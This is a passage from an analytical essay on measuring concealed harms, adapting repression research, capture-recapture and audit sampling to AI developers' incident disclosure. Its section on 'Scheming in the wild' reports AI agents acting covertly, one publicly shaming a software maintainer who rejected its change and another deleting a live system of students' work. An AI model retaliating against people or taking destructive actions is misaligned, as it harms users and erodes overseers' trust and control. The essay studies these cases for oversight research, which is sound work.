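Titova and colleagues claim as an advantage that a regime can't defeat the method merely by hiding its acts better, since researchers don't look for hidden acts. They suggest that a regime might still interfere with the public's inferences by repressing people who pose no threat, so that the public can no longer conclude from seeing repression that activists have organised.

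### Inferring repression from surprise

Mehdi Shadmehr, one of the paper's four authors, has also worked on a method that uses news of protests instead of surveys. In *Surveillance of Repression* (2025), Andirin, Neggers and colleagues study how regimes stop protests before they start. In March 2011, for example, Zimbabwe's authorities learned of a planned march, sent out riot police and arrested organisers, and the march did not take place. Outsiders can see much less of this kind of prevention than of soldiers firing on a crowd.

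In the model, the opposition can announce a protest publicly or plan it in secret, which takes more effort. The regime looks for signs of protest and blocks any protest whose probability exceeds a cutoff. With a cutoff of 20%, it would block any protest it thought more than 20% likely, so the protests that did occur would come as a surprise. If outsiders see widely expected protests go ahead, the cutoff must be high and the regime fairly tolerant.

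Andirin and colleagues explain why a count of protests isn't enough to show how strictly a regime prevents them. Protests on half of all days could occur under a strict regime whose opponents plan in secret, or under a tolerant one whose opponents manage to organise only half of the time. Researchers also need to know how predictable the protests were. Unless they have all the information the regime had, they can establish only an upper limit on how strict it was, because the regime may have foreseen and tolerated protests that the researchers couldn't predict.

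Andirin and colleagues took their advance warnings from security alerts that the risk-management firm Crisis24 sent to its clients from 2010 to 2019. Their main index is 0 for a month with a protest that the alerts had flagged beforehand, and 1 for any other month. The alerts reported a disaster in 89% of the months in which a country suffered a severe natural disaster, but they included only 24% of the protests that an academic database listed in large Iranian cities.

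On Andirin and colleagues' index, a month without any protest scores 1, as does a month without visible repression on Titova and colleagues' index. Andirin and colleagues therefore checked their index against seven periods of martial law or emergency rule. In Bahrain in 2011, it rose during martial law even though protests continued. In Thailand, it often stayed high after martial law formally ended in April 2015, when similar restrictions were reportedly still in force.

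Across the seven cases, the index rose by an average of 0.37 in the six months after repression intensified. When the researchers assigned the same episodes to random countries and dates, the average increase exceeded 0.17 only 2.5% of the time. But they had to judge from written accounts when repression had intensified. When they used the official dates of martial law and emergencies instead, the increase was 0.15, which chance could explain.

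They also found that governments and international bodies were more likely to announce sanctions over human rights or democracy after regimes had violently suppressed protests or arrested protesters, but not after regimes had prevented protests. In their model, punishing only visible force encourages regimes to rely more on prevention.

Andirin and colleagues thus calculate only an upper limit, while Titova and colleagues calculate a single figure. Andirin and colleagues can also compare their index with episodes in which other evidence shows what the regime was doing. To test *R* in the same way, researchers would need a period with both regular opinion polls and an independent record of the repression the regime hid.

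## The case that only independent observation can size the concealed part

On another view, nobody can use what a developer chooses to reveal to estimate how much it conceals, so researchers have to observe incidents by a route the developer doesn't control or examine its internal records. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, take this view of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its users or developers don't share. They think that scheming and related behaviour are almost certainly more common than their data suggest, but that nobody can tell how much more common without developers' internal monitoring data.

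### Incidents that users post online

Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched the social network X for incidents that users had made public themselves. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, they collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI together with words suggesting deception, disobedience or alarm, and that contained an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. An inexpensive language model discarded the posts clearly unrelated to scheming, which left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the evidence in each post from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot for which scheming, or something like it, was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. Of these posts, 895 scored 5 or more, and they described 698 separate incidents.

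Most of the incidents were mild. About three quarters scored exactly 5, and only one scored above 7. In that case, an agent published a blog post shaming the volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used software library, after he rejected a change it had proposed. In a less strategic but more destructive case, Claude Code deleted a live system that held two and a half years of students' work. The 698 incidents include behaviour that is only related to scheming, such as ignoring an instruction without hiding it, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that some of it may be incompetence.

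Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. Models may have become more prone to such behaviour, but people may also have used agents more or become more willing to post good evidence.

The AI Incident Database had only a small fraction of these incidents. Developers can't stop users from posting screenshots, so the count doesn't depend on developers' willingness to disclose. But users have to notice the behaviour, find it remarkable and be free to share it, and programmers often can't share what happens at work. If an agent hides its actions well, its user has nothing to post, and if an incident happens inside the developer's own offices, no user sees it. The posts therefore raise the minimum established by the databases, but they don't show how far the total exceeds it.

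### Two lists and their overlap

Capture-recapture can sometimes estimate a total from incomplete lists. The method comes from ecology, where researchers mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose one database lists 200 incidents, another lists 150, and 30 are in both. The first database then has 30 of the second one's 150 incidents, or 20%. If it also has 20% of all incidents, its 200 entries imply a total of 1,000:

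estimated total = 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000.

The two databases contain 320 different incidents between them, so an estimated 680 are in neither. Because the overlap is small, the 95% confidence interval for the total runs from roughly 700 to 1,300, even if every assumption holds.

The main assumption is that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident in one database is no more likely than any other to be in the second. AI incident databases are unlikely to meet this condition. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analyses 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that the AIID, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's monitor all rely mainly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reports. A single newspaper article can put an incident in all three. The databases therefore overlap more than independent lists would, which makes the estimate too low.

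Other problems make the overlap too small. Volunteers may skip incidents that another database already has, and the databases define incidents differently. The table shows how much the estimate changes if the overlap doubles or halves while the lists stay the same length.

| Incidents on both lists | Estimated total | Estimated number on neither list |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (for example, because of shared news sources) | 500 | 210 |
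| 30 | 1,000 | 680 |
| 15 (for example, because volunteers avoid duplicates) | 2,000 | 1,665 |

Errors in matching records have the same effect. Shaffer Shane and colleagues' deduplication software merged six posts about Claude deleting data, but a manual check showed that they described six separate events. False matches like these inflate the overlap. Allmendinger and colleagues took the opposite risk when they merged the three databases. They told a language model to keep records separate if a match was uncertain, because leaving a duplicate is better than erasing an incident. That rule is sensible for building a collection of incidents, but in a capture-recapture study every missed match would raise the estimate.

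Nobody seems to have published a capture-recapture estimate for AI incident databases. Such an estimate requires the number of incidents in each database and the number that each pair of databases shares. The published totals for the merged data don't provide these numbers, because they treat the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository as one list and, from the OECD's monitor, include only the incidents it added to that list. Researchers may be able to count the incidents they need in the data that Allmendinger and colleagues released.

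### Incidents with no chance of appearing

Even a perfect set of matches wouldn't reveal how much developers conceal, because capture-recapture applied to news-based databases mainly measures the press-reported incidents that the editors missed. Suppose 10,000 incidents occur and only 1,000 reach the press. One database records 20% of those 1,000 and another independently records 15%, which again gives lists of 200 and 150 with 30 in common. The resulting estimate of 1,000 is correct for incidents that reached the press but omits the other 9,000. If developers hid another 50,000 incidents, the lists and the estimate would stay the same.

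Incidents that are merely hard to notice can also make an estimate based on the overlap between databases too low. Suppose there are 1,000 conspicuous incidents, of which each database independently picks up 30%, and 1,000 obscure ones, of which each picks up 1%. Each database then lists 310 incidents, and about 90 are on both lists. The estimated total is 310 × 310 / 90, or about 1,070, when the true total is 2,000. The overlap consists almost entirely of conspicuous incidents, so the estimate leaves out most of the obscure ones. Researchers can estimate each kind of incident separately, but here they would probably find no obscure incidents on both lists, and the formula would require dividing by zero.

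Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, argued that reasonable models of how detection varies can predict almost the same observations from populations of very different sizes. In such cases, even a very large sample can't show which model is right.

*Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) gives an example in which researchers set traps six times and see 100 different animals. Every animal has at least a 5% chance of being seen at some point, so none is invisible. If detection probabilities are spread evenly over a range, about 22 animals remain unseen. If the animals instead fall into three groups, each with its own probability, about 15 do. The two assumptions predict exactly the same data. In another example, two common models fit almost equally well,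 but one implies 83 unseen animals and the other 156.

Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006) responded in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* that the data do determine the size of the population within particular families of models. Researchers still need some other reason to choose one family, as Link had also recognised. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that, with one standard way of fitting the model, estimates of the undetected share settle on the highest lower bound that the data can support. On this reading, a capture-recapture figure can give a minimum number of missing cases, but not a maximum.

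### A test with a known answer

Researchers can seldom check a capture-recapture estimate against the truth. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, checked the method on AI agents' logs by replaying recorded sessions on a test system that kept a separate, complete count of the agents' actions. Two sets of logs recorded the actions, and Theodoro repeatedly shut down the software that forwarded the logs, so both lost entries at the same time. A third record showed the state the agents had left the system in, such as changes to its data.

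The estimated range included the true number of actions in most runs when all three records were used, but almost never when only the two logs were used. The same breakdowns affected both logs, so an action missing from one was often missing from the other, and the estimates were far too low. The third record, of the system's final state, helped because it didn't depend on the software that had failed.

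For AI incidents, this suggests adding a list that doesn't originate in the press, such as hospital records, insurance claims or complaints to regulators. The posts on X are only partly independent of the press, since journalists pick up stories that spread there. Even a better list must meet conditions that nobody can check from the estimate itself. In further tests, Theodoro made log entries slightly more likely to disappear if they concerned actions that left no trace in the final state. The estimated ranges barely widened, but they then usually missed the true number. Similarly, if the press and the courts both overlook less visible harms, a researcher could get a narrow range around a badly wrong total.

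### Who killed more people in Peru

Capture-recapture has had a large role in human rights work, and a dispute over Peru shows how much its estimates can depend on its assumptions. From 1980 to 2000, the Peruvian state fought the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement. Statisticians working for the country's truth commission combined several lists of victims and estimated in 2003 that 69,280 people had died or disappeared, with a confidence interval from 61,007 to 77,552, according to ScienceBlog's *Analysis doubles previous estimates of Peru killings*. The lists contained only about 24,000 victims.

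The estimate also reversed which side had killed more people, from the state in the raw records to the Shining Path. Rendon (2019), in *Capturing correctly*, objected to the unusual, indirect method behind this reversal. Few of the Shining Path's killings appeared on any list except the commission's own, so the lists overlapped too little for a direct estimate. The statisticians instead estimated the killings by all perpetrators and those by the state, and subtracted the second figure from the first. Any error in either figure carried over to the estimate for the Shining Path. Rendon proposed making direct estimates for the few groups of cases where the data allowed it, and extrapolating from these to the rest.

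The original statisticians replied in *The Statistics of Mortality Due to Conflict in Peru* (Human Rights Data Analysis Group, 2019) that they believed Rendon's analyses and results were wrong. Each approach depends on an assumption about killings that few lists recorded. The commission's subtraction relies on two estimates both being accurate, while Rendon's extrapolation relies on the well-documented groups resembling the others.

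Anyone who used capture-recapture to rank AI developers would face a similar choice. Suppose one company's incidents appear in several databases, while another's appear almost entirely in one because the other databases don't follow the press in the country where it operates. The second company could have far more unlisted incidents, but its estimate would be unstable because so few of its incidents appear in more than one database. The ranking could then depend on how the researcher dealt with that instability.

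An estimate of how many cases are missing also does not show how much harm they did. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several reporting systems to estimate how many fatal incidents went unrecorded, and it also estimates how many people died in them. Suppose the 320 incidents listed in the two databases harmed ten people each, for a total of 3,200. If the 680 unlisted incidents harmed two people each, they would add 1,360 victims. If they harmed twenty each, because developers take more care to hide serious incidents, they would add 13,600.

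### When scrutiny suddenly increases

Hidden misconduct can also come to light when outsiders begin to look much harder at some companies than at others. In late 2001, a scandal at the energy company Enron brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which also audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old frauds. Journalists and investors were also searching these companies for similar frauds.

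Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used this to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. They compared the share of Andersen's former clients at which fraud came to light with the share among companies that had other auditors. They included only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, so the new scrutiny couldn't have deterred anyone from committing them. If the scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, and fraud had been equally common in both groups, then

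normal chance of detection = rate of revealed fraud at other companies / rate at former Andersen clients.

For example, suppose each group has 1,000 companies, 90 of which are committing fraud. If 90 frauds are detected in the Andersen group and 30 in the other, the normal chance of detection is 30/90, or one third.

The estimated chance of detection varied with the measure of misconduct. It was 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed, 0.34 for corrections to accounts that went beyond clerical errors, 0.47 for securities fraud in general, and 0.52 for cases in which the US securities regulator took action over a company's accounts. Dyck and colleagues considered the first two measures best suited to the comparison. Their preferred estimate was 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45, which means that about two frauds went undetected for each one detected. They concluded that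 10% of large public companies were committing securities fraud in an average year, with an interval from 7% to 14%. These are alleged frauds, because the companies settled before a verdict.

The new auditors and journalists probably missed some frauds. If each group in the example really had 120 frauds, and scrutiny exposed only 90 of them among Andersen's former clients, the normal chance of detection would be 30/120, or a quarter. Dyck and colleagues therefore call their estimate of the chance of detection an upper limit and their estimate of the amount of fraud a lower limit.

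Assuming that fraud was equally common in both groups could lead to the opposite error. If Andersen's clients had been twice as likely to commit fraud, a ratio of one third would mean that the normal chance of detection was two thirds, with only one hidden fraud for every two detected. Andersen's reputation makes this a natural worry, but Dyck and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which its clients had to correct their accounts no more often than similar companies did. They also compared the two groups in their own sample.

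Insiders committed these frauds and so knew about them, which means an estimate of this kind comes closer to measuring what companies conceal than an estimate of everything that goes unnoticed would. Dyck and colleagues also used earlier research to estimate the loss, at 25% of a company's share value for a detected fraud and 11% for an undetected one. Undetected frauds make up two thirds of all frauds, but by these estimates they account for slightly less than half of the total loss.

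To repeat this for AI, researchers would need outsiders to start examining some companies' past incidents for a reason unrelated to how many they had. Anthropic's search of its old test records doesn't qualify, because Anthropic ran the search itself and there was no comparison group of similar developers. There may never be enough leading developers for such a comparison. Companies that use AI are a better prospect because there are thousands of them. If a firm that checked hiring software for hundreds of employers lost its reputation, for example, those employers might all have to commission new checks at once. Researchers could then compare the problems found by the new checks with those found at employers that had used other checkers.

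### A random sample of the logs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can collect comprehensive data on incidents involving their own systems, but that outsiders can't analyse data that stays inside the company. An outside auditor who could sample sessions at random from a developer's logs could estimate how many incidents the logs contain, without waiting for a scandal or relying on what the developer chooses to disclose.

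Suppose a developer's agents complete 50 million sessions in three months. An auditor reads a random sample of 10,000 and finds eight in which the agent did harm. The estimated rate is 0.08%, or 40,000 sessions. Because eight is a small number, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 17,000 to 79,000. The auditor then checks the eight sessions against the developer's internal records and public statements. The developer knew of five and had made none of them public. This gives an estimate of 25,000 concealed cases, with an interval from about 8,000 to 58,000. The developer had missed the other three. None of the methods based on public lists can separate concealed incidents from undetected ones.

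Rare incidents require much larger samples. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 runs would contain none about 65% of the time. An auditor who finds no incidents in 10,000 sessions can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.03%, which allows up to about 15,000 cases among 50 million sessions.

Auditors can find harmful sessions more easily by using software to flag suspicious ones and reading more of those. Suppose the software flags one million of the 50 million sessions. The auditor reads 5,000 of the flagged sessions and finds 50 harmful ones, which implies about 10,000 in the flagged group. The auditor also reads 5,000 of the other 49 million sessions and finds none. That group could still plausibly contain as many as about 29,000 harmful sessions, almost three times the estimate for the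 flagged group. An estimate of the total therefore also depends on how carefully the auditor checks the sessions the software didn't flag.

Reviewers also make mistakes and disagree with each other. If they wrongly classified one harmless session in a thousand as harmful, a sample of 10,000 would produce about ten false cases, more than the eight real ones in the first example. When two experts scored 52 posts for Shaffer Shane and colleagues, their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. An auditor would therefore need at least two people to read each apparent case and some of the apparently harmless sessions.

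Independent observation requires much more access than a developer gives by publishing a report. The auditor has to draw the sample of sessions, and the developer mustn't be able to remove any beforehand. The logs also have to be complete. Theodoro notes that the usual technical safeguards can show that nobody altered an entry, but not that every action was recorded. The auditor also needs the developer's complaints and bug reports to find out what the developer knew. Sessions contain users' private conversations and business secrets, so a law or contract would have to permit the auditor to read them and protect what the auditor learns.

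Even with all this, an audit would miss harm that doesn't show in the session, such as the effects of an unfair credit score. If the model runs on a customer's own computers, the developer may have no log.

### Upper and lower limits

Without an audit, researchers may still be able to bound the probability that an incident is reported. If a developer has 100 reported incidents and that probability is between 5% and 20%, the total is between 500 and 2,000, so between 400 and 1,900 incidents are unreported. If the developer knew of between 30% and 70% of those, it concealed between 120 and 1,330. This range is wide, but it rules out the possibility that the developer concealed almost none or many thousands.

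A range for harm will usually be wider than a range for incidents. Suppose the total number of incidents is between 5 and 20 times the reported number, and the unreported incidents are on average between half and twice as severe as the reported ones. Total harm is then between 3 and 39 times the reported harm.

Trends are hard to establish when the probability that an incident is reported is known only within a wide range. If reports rise from 100 to 150 and that probability could be anywhere from 5% to 20% in each year, incidents may have fallen by more than 60% or risen sixfold. But researchers may know more about how the probability has changed than about its level. If it rose or fell by at most a quarter, incidents increased by between 20% and 100%, whatever the initial probability. Similarly, if users had become 1.7 times as likely to post an incident, in line with the growth in all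 posts that passed the first screening, the 4.9-fold rise that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found would still mean that incidents rose about 2.9-fold.

Capture-recapture estimates can also allow for a range of dependence between lists. Theodoro tried this with the agents' logs, by setting a limit on how strongly two records could be related. The measure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of being on the second list for incidents that are on the first list and for those that aren't. It equals 1 if the lists are independent. For two lists,

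number on neither list = odds ratio × (only on first × only on second) / on both.

In the earlier example, 170 incidents are only on the first list, 120 are only on the second and 30 are on both. If the odds ratio is between 1 and 3, between 680 and 2,040 incidents are on neither list, and the total is between 1,000 and 2,360. The true total could still be above this range if some incidents had no chance of reaching either list.

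The upper limit on the number of incidents is harder to set than the lower limit, because it depends on the lowest reporting probability that researchers consider possible. With 100 reports, a minimum probability of 5% allows at most 2,000 incidents, but a minimum of 1% allows 10,000. If some kinds of incident may never be reported, there is no upper limit. Researchers can't get a minimum from public records for incidents that developers hide successfully, but they can get one from an audit. Suppose the developer in the audit example had disclosed 400 incidents in the same three months. The audit found between 17,000 and 79,000, so the reporting probability would have been between about 0.5% and 2.3%.

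Researchers could use that range for later, unaudited periods, as long as the developer's willingness to disclose and the mix of incidents hadn't changed much. But the developer might disclose more when it expects an audit, which would make the range too high for other periods and the estimated number of incidents too low. Auditors could reduce this problem by choosing the period at random and announcing it only after it had ended.

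## Whether the repression model fits AI developers

Nobody appears to have published an application of Titova and colleagues' model of repressive governments to AI developers, and the closest published models each leave out part of the developer's decision. If the formula derived from the model held for developers, it would be an easier alternative to auditing their logs.

Some models let the developer choose how safe to be, but not whether to hide the results. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), a company decides whether to pay extra to make a product safe, and a user decides whether to adopt it. The user can rely on media that investigate the company or on media that avoid that expense and give random recommendations. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds regulators and examines whether commentators do more good by investigating regulators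 or developers. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates AI providers that have incidents at random, at a base rate of 20% per round that varies with their safety effort. The simulation includes neither whistleblowers nor regulators who discover hidden failures during an audit.

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models the decision to disclose in detail but leaves out prevention. A laboratory has verifiable evidence that its AI has a dangerous capability, such as finding serious flaws in widely used software. If it publishes a warning, others can patch the software, but a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. The laboratory publishes when

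cost of reporting < benefit of reporting − (loss if the rival speeds up × probability that it does).

A laboratory with a valuable lead has more to lose, so it withholds more. In Ding's numerical example, publishing a warning brings a benefit of 4, but the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. When that happens, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and any other laboratory loses 1. Advanced laboratories therefore publish only if reporting costs less than 2.18, while others publish if it costs less than 3.39. Reporting costs are spread evenly from 0 to 12, so advanced laboratories publish 18% of their dangerous findings and the others 28%.

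When Ding raises the benefit to 7 through a larger subsidy, these shares rise to 33% and 50%, but the rival now speeds up after every warning. Warnings become 81% more common, and the risk of an accident goes from slightly lower than it would be without any warnings to higher. Warnings and accident risk rise together here because the warnings provoke the rival, and nothing similar happens in the repression model. The laboratories in Ding's model also disclose what their systems could do, which is closer to a hazard than to an incident.

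### Which parts correspond

The table pairs the parts of the repression model with their nearest equivalents at an AI developer.

| Repression model | AI developer | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Regime | Developer | Good |
| Activists organise | A project will do harm unless the developer acts | Poor |
| Concession | Prevention, or a public repair | Partial |
| Open repression | Harm that the developer reports | Good |
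| Concealed repression | Harm that the developer hides | Good |
| Public | Users, customers, courts and regulators | Partial |
| Protest | Lawsuits, lost custom and new rules | Partial |

The developer's position is a lot like the regime's. The developer knows more than the public does, and it can spend resources to avoid the harm, admit the harm and take the consequences, or spend resources to hide it. Some harms are also harder to hide than others. A chatbot's bad advice may leave no trace outside one user's account, whereas an agent that breaks into another company's system leaves evidence there too.

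A lawsuit for damages fails if nobody was hurt, just as a protest fails if no activists have organised. But legislators can tighten the rules over a risk that has not yet hurt anyone. The stakes also differ, because in the model a regime loses everything if a protest succeeds, while the law usually caps a fine. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices. A developer can treat such a fine as a cost of doing business.

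The model treats the public as a single actor that sees one set of news. AI developers face several audiences, and one may learn of a harm that another does not. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities but need not tell the public, so a harm can be revealed to regulators and concealed from everyone else. Ding's rival is another audience, and a developer may keep quiet because of the rival even if it has nothing to fear from users or regulators.

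Concession has two possible counterparts among AI developers, and neither fits well. One is public repair. The robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023, and Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Both repairs came after the harm. The other is prevention, which avoids the harm but which outsiders rarely see. A developer's silence can therefore mean that it found a fault and fixed it in time, a possibility that the repression model doesn't include.

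Activists are the hardest part of the repression model to match to AI development. Fear of repression can stop them from organising, but a company's harsh treatment of earlier software faults does not prevent new ones. A hostile company may frighten users or employees out of complaining, which makes harm harder to detect without making it rarer.

It is also unclear what would correspond to good and bad activists. We could divide demands on a developer into those that would benefit the public and those that wouldn't, and the repression model would then require the beneficial ones to cost the developer less to grant. That may be true of a request to correct an error in a translation system. But if the public would gain most from the withdrawal of a popular product, the most beneficial demand could also cost the developer the most. In that case, Titova and colleagues' results reverse and their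 formula no longer applies.

### A model with three choices

Enough of the repression model fits AI developers to support a simpler model, which doesn't come from any published source. It leaves out activists and public opinion and keeps the developer's choice between preventing harm, reporting it and hiding it.

A developer has 100 risky projects, such as product launches or tests of new agents. Each will cause one harm of equal severity unless the developer prevents it. For each project, prevention costs *s*, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Hiding the harm costs *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to *C*. Reporting it brings a disclosure penalty *d*, the same for every project. The developer knows all three costs and picks the cheapest option.

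Suppose the penalty is 0.6 and concealment costs 0.9. If prevention costs 0.5, the developer prevents the harm. If prevention costs 0.8, it lets the harm happen and reports it. If prevention costs 0.8 but concealment costs only 0.3, it hides the harm instead of reporting it.

The developer reports a harm when prevention and concealment both cost more than *d*. The probability is 1 − *d* for prevention and 1 − *d*/*C* for concealment, so

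reported share = (1 − *d*)(1 − *d*/*C*).

It hides a harm when concealment is the cheapest option. For any concealment cost *c* below *d*, this requires prevention to cost more than *c*, which has probability 1 − *c*. Adding this up over all values of *c* from 0 to *d* gives

hidden share = (*d* − *d*²/2)/*C*.

The sum of the two simplifies to

total harm = 1 − *d* + *d*²/(2*C*).

These formulas hold as long as *d* is no greater than *C* or 1. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

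| | *d* | *C* | Prevented | Reported | Hidden | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 2 | 51 | 28 | 21 | 49 |
| Cheaper concealment | 0.6 | 0.8 | 37.5 | 10 | 52.5 | 62.5 |
| Higher penalty | 0.8 | 2 | 64 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Twice as many projects | 0.6 | 2 | 102 | 56 | 42 | 98 |

When concealment is easier, reports fall by almost two thirds while total harm rises by more than a quarter. The developer hides 31.5 more harms than before. It would otherwise have reported 18 of these and prevented the other 13.5, which is why the total goes up. Titova and colleagues found the same pattern for repression, and it appears here without any activists or protests.

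A higher penalty reduces reports by 57% but harm by only 27%, so the drop in reports overstates the improvement. The gap arises partly because the developer hides slightly more. Doubling the number of projects doubles both reports and harm.

The number of reports and the amount of harm move in opposite directions when the cost of concealment changes, but in the same direction when the penalty or the number of projects changes. Someone who knows only that reports have dropped from 28 to about 10 therefore can't tell whether harm has risen or fallen by a quarter.

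Several things may also change at once, and the reported count can then stay flat while total harm falls sharply. For example, a new law might bring both fines and inspections, raising the penalty from 0.6 to 0.8 and *C* from 0.8 to 1.6. The developer would report 10 harms before and after, but total harm would fall from 62.5 to 40.

Raising the penalty also stops having any effect once *d* reaches *C*, because hiding is then always better for the developer than reporting, so it reports nothing. With *C* = 0.8, harm stays at 60 however high the penalty goes.

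### Where the rule breaks down

The rule assumes that a hidden harm stays hidden. If a share *p* of the harms a developer tries to hide leak out, and each leak brings the usual penalty, the public count can rise with harm. With *p* = 20% and *d* = 0.6, cutting *C* from 2 to 0.8 lowers the count from 33 to 24 while harm rises from 46 to 54. But with *p* = 50% and *d* = 0.9, the same cut raises the count from 11 to 14 and harm from 15 to 23, because easier concealment leads the developer to prevent less and enough of the additional harm leaks. In general, cutting *C* raises both the count and harm if *pd*/2 is greater than 1 − *d*, which requires a heavy penalty and frequent leaks.

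The rule also assumes that the developer can't change the cost of concealment, but research on crime suggests otherwise. Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in *Deterrence and avoidance*, showed that harsher punishment can increase crime if offenders can spend money on avoiding punishment. Langlais, in *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence*, found conditions under which tougher policies lead to fewer arrests but more crime.

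The three-choice model produces the same result if the developer can invest in secrecy. Suppose stricter confidentiality agreements and shorter storage of logs would halve *C* from 2 to 1, at a one-off cost of 6. With a penalty of 0.6, this would save the developer 5.4 over its 100 projects, so it doesn't invest. With a penalty of 0.8, it would save 7.5, so it does. Reports then fall from 28 to 4 and harm rises from 49 to 52. An observer who knew that the government had raised the penalty and saw reports fall this much would probably call the policy a success.

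Developers also decide repeatedly whether to report incidents, and may value a reputation for candour. Dye showed in 2017 that higher damages awards can reduce voluntary disclosure by companies. That result doesn't generally hold in the model in *Damages and Materiality* (2024), where managers receive news at random times between compulsory reports. As damages rise in this model, a company may switch from disclosing sparingly to disclosing everything it learns. An AI developer could likewise report more after a penalty rises, though the damages in the model concern investors rather than people injured by a product.

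Outsiders may also grow suspicious of silence. Suppose this suspicion lowers the developer's payoff by 0.2 for every project about which it says nothing. If outsiders could see prevention, the penalty would apply only to hidden harms. With *d* = 0.6 and *C* = 2, reports would rise from 28 to 32 and harm would fall from 49 to 44. But if outsiders can't tell a prevented harm from a hidden one, suspicion also makes prevention less worthwhile, and reports rise to 48 and harm to 64. The difference comes entirely from whether outsiders can see prevention, which is the developer's version of a concession. This is one of the places where the repression model fits AI badly.

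The three-choice model fits worst for harms that bring no penalty. It implies that a developer would report all of them, since it would not be penalized for doing so. Allmendinger and colleagues compared incidents with the risks that companies described in filings to investors, and found almost the reverse. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The researchers suggest that such harms seldom give any individual a claim against the company. Filings cover what matters to investors, so this is only indirect evidence about what developers would tell the public.

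A likely explanation is that investigating and describing a harm takes effort, while staying silent about one that nobody can trace takes none. If the total effort of reporting is 0.1 and hiding never takes more than that, the developer reports nothing and prevents only 5 of the 100 harms. Such harms would be common but almost absent from the record.

### Twelve reports, several totals

Even if researchers knew the formulas above and knew that a developer had reported 12 harms, they couldn't calculate the total, because each row of this table gives 12 reports after rounding.

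| Projects | *d* | *C* | Share of harms the developer notices | Hidden | Undetected | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 0.6 | 2 | All | 9 | 0 | 21 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 2 | All | 24 | 0 | 36 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 6/7 | All | 49 | 0 | 61 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 2 | One fifth | 6 | 72 | 90 |

The two middle rows are the simplest comparison. Both developers have 100 projects, notice every harm they cause and report 12, but one causes 36 harms and the other 61. The first faces a high penalty and finds harm hard to hide, so it prevents most harm. The second faces a lower penalty and can hide harm easily.

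In the last row, the developer is no more secretive than in the first, but it fails to notice four in five of the harms it causes. It expects no penalty for those, so it has less reason to prevent harm. It causes more harms than in any other row but conceals the fewest, only six.

Knowing the number of projects helps less than one might expect. With 100 projects and a developer that notices everything, 12 reports are consistent with any total from 12 to almost 100. Researchers would have to measure the penalty as well. If *r* is the reported share, the formulas then give

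total harm = (1 − *d*) + (*d*/2) × [1 − *r*/(1 − *d*)].

With *r* = 0.12, a penalty *d* of 0.6 gives a total of 61, as in the table. The total would be 69 if the true penalty were 0.5, and 51 if it were 0.7. An error of that size is easy to make, because *d* must be on the same scale as the cost of prevention. Researchers might estimate what a developer lost in fines and business after an incident, but they would also need to know the cost of preventing the most expensive one.

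### The original formula applied to AI

Titova and colleagues' formula uses public opinion, so it doesn't require measuring penalties or concealment costs. It sets total repression equal to γ − [(*q* − *q′*)/(1 − *q*)] × revealed repression, where γ is the probability that activists organise, and *q* and *q′* are the public's belief, before and after seeing repression, that the activists are good.

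For AI, γ would be the share of projects that will do harm unless the developer acts. Nobody outside the company knows this share, and the company may not either. In the three-choice model, γ accounts for the difference between 43 projects and 100.

For repression, Titova and colleagues remove γ by adding the probability that nobody organises, reasoning that fear keeps activists at home. The same step gives absurd results for AI, because it counts a harmless project as if it were a form of harm. Suppose a careful developer has 1,000 projects, of which ten are risky, and prevents all ten harms. Its index is 0.99 for the harmless projects plus 0 for harm, or 0.99. A reckless developer with 990 risky projects that all cause harm gets almost the same score, 0.01 + 0.99, or 1. This can't be fixed, because the step depends on activists who can be afraid.

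The beliefs are also hard to match. A suitable survey might ask people how likely the public would be to benefit if a developer's critics got the changes they demand. Researchers would have to ask this before and after each incident became public, separately for each developer. It isn't clear that any existing survey does this, and general questions about trust in AI or support for regulation would measure something else.

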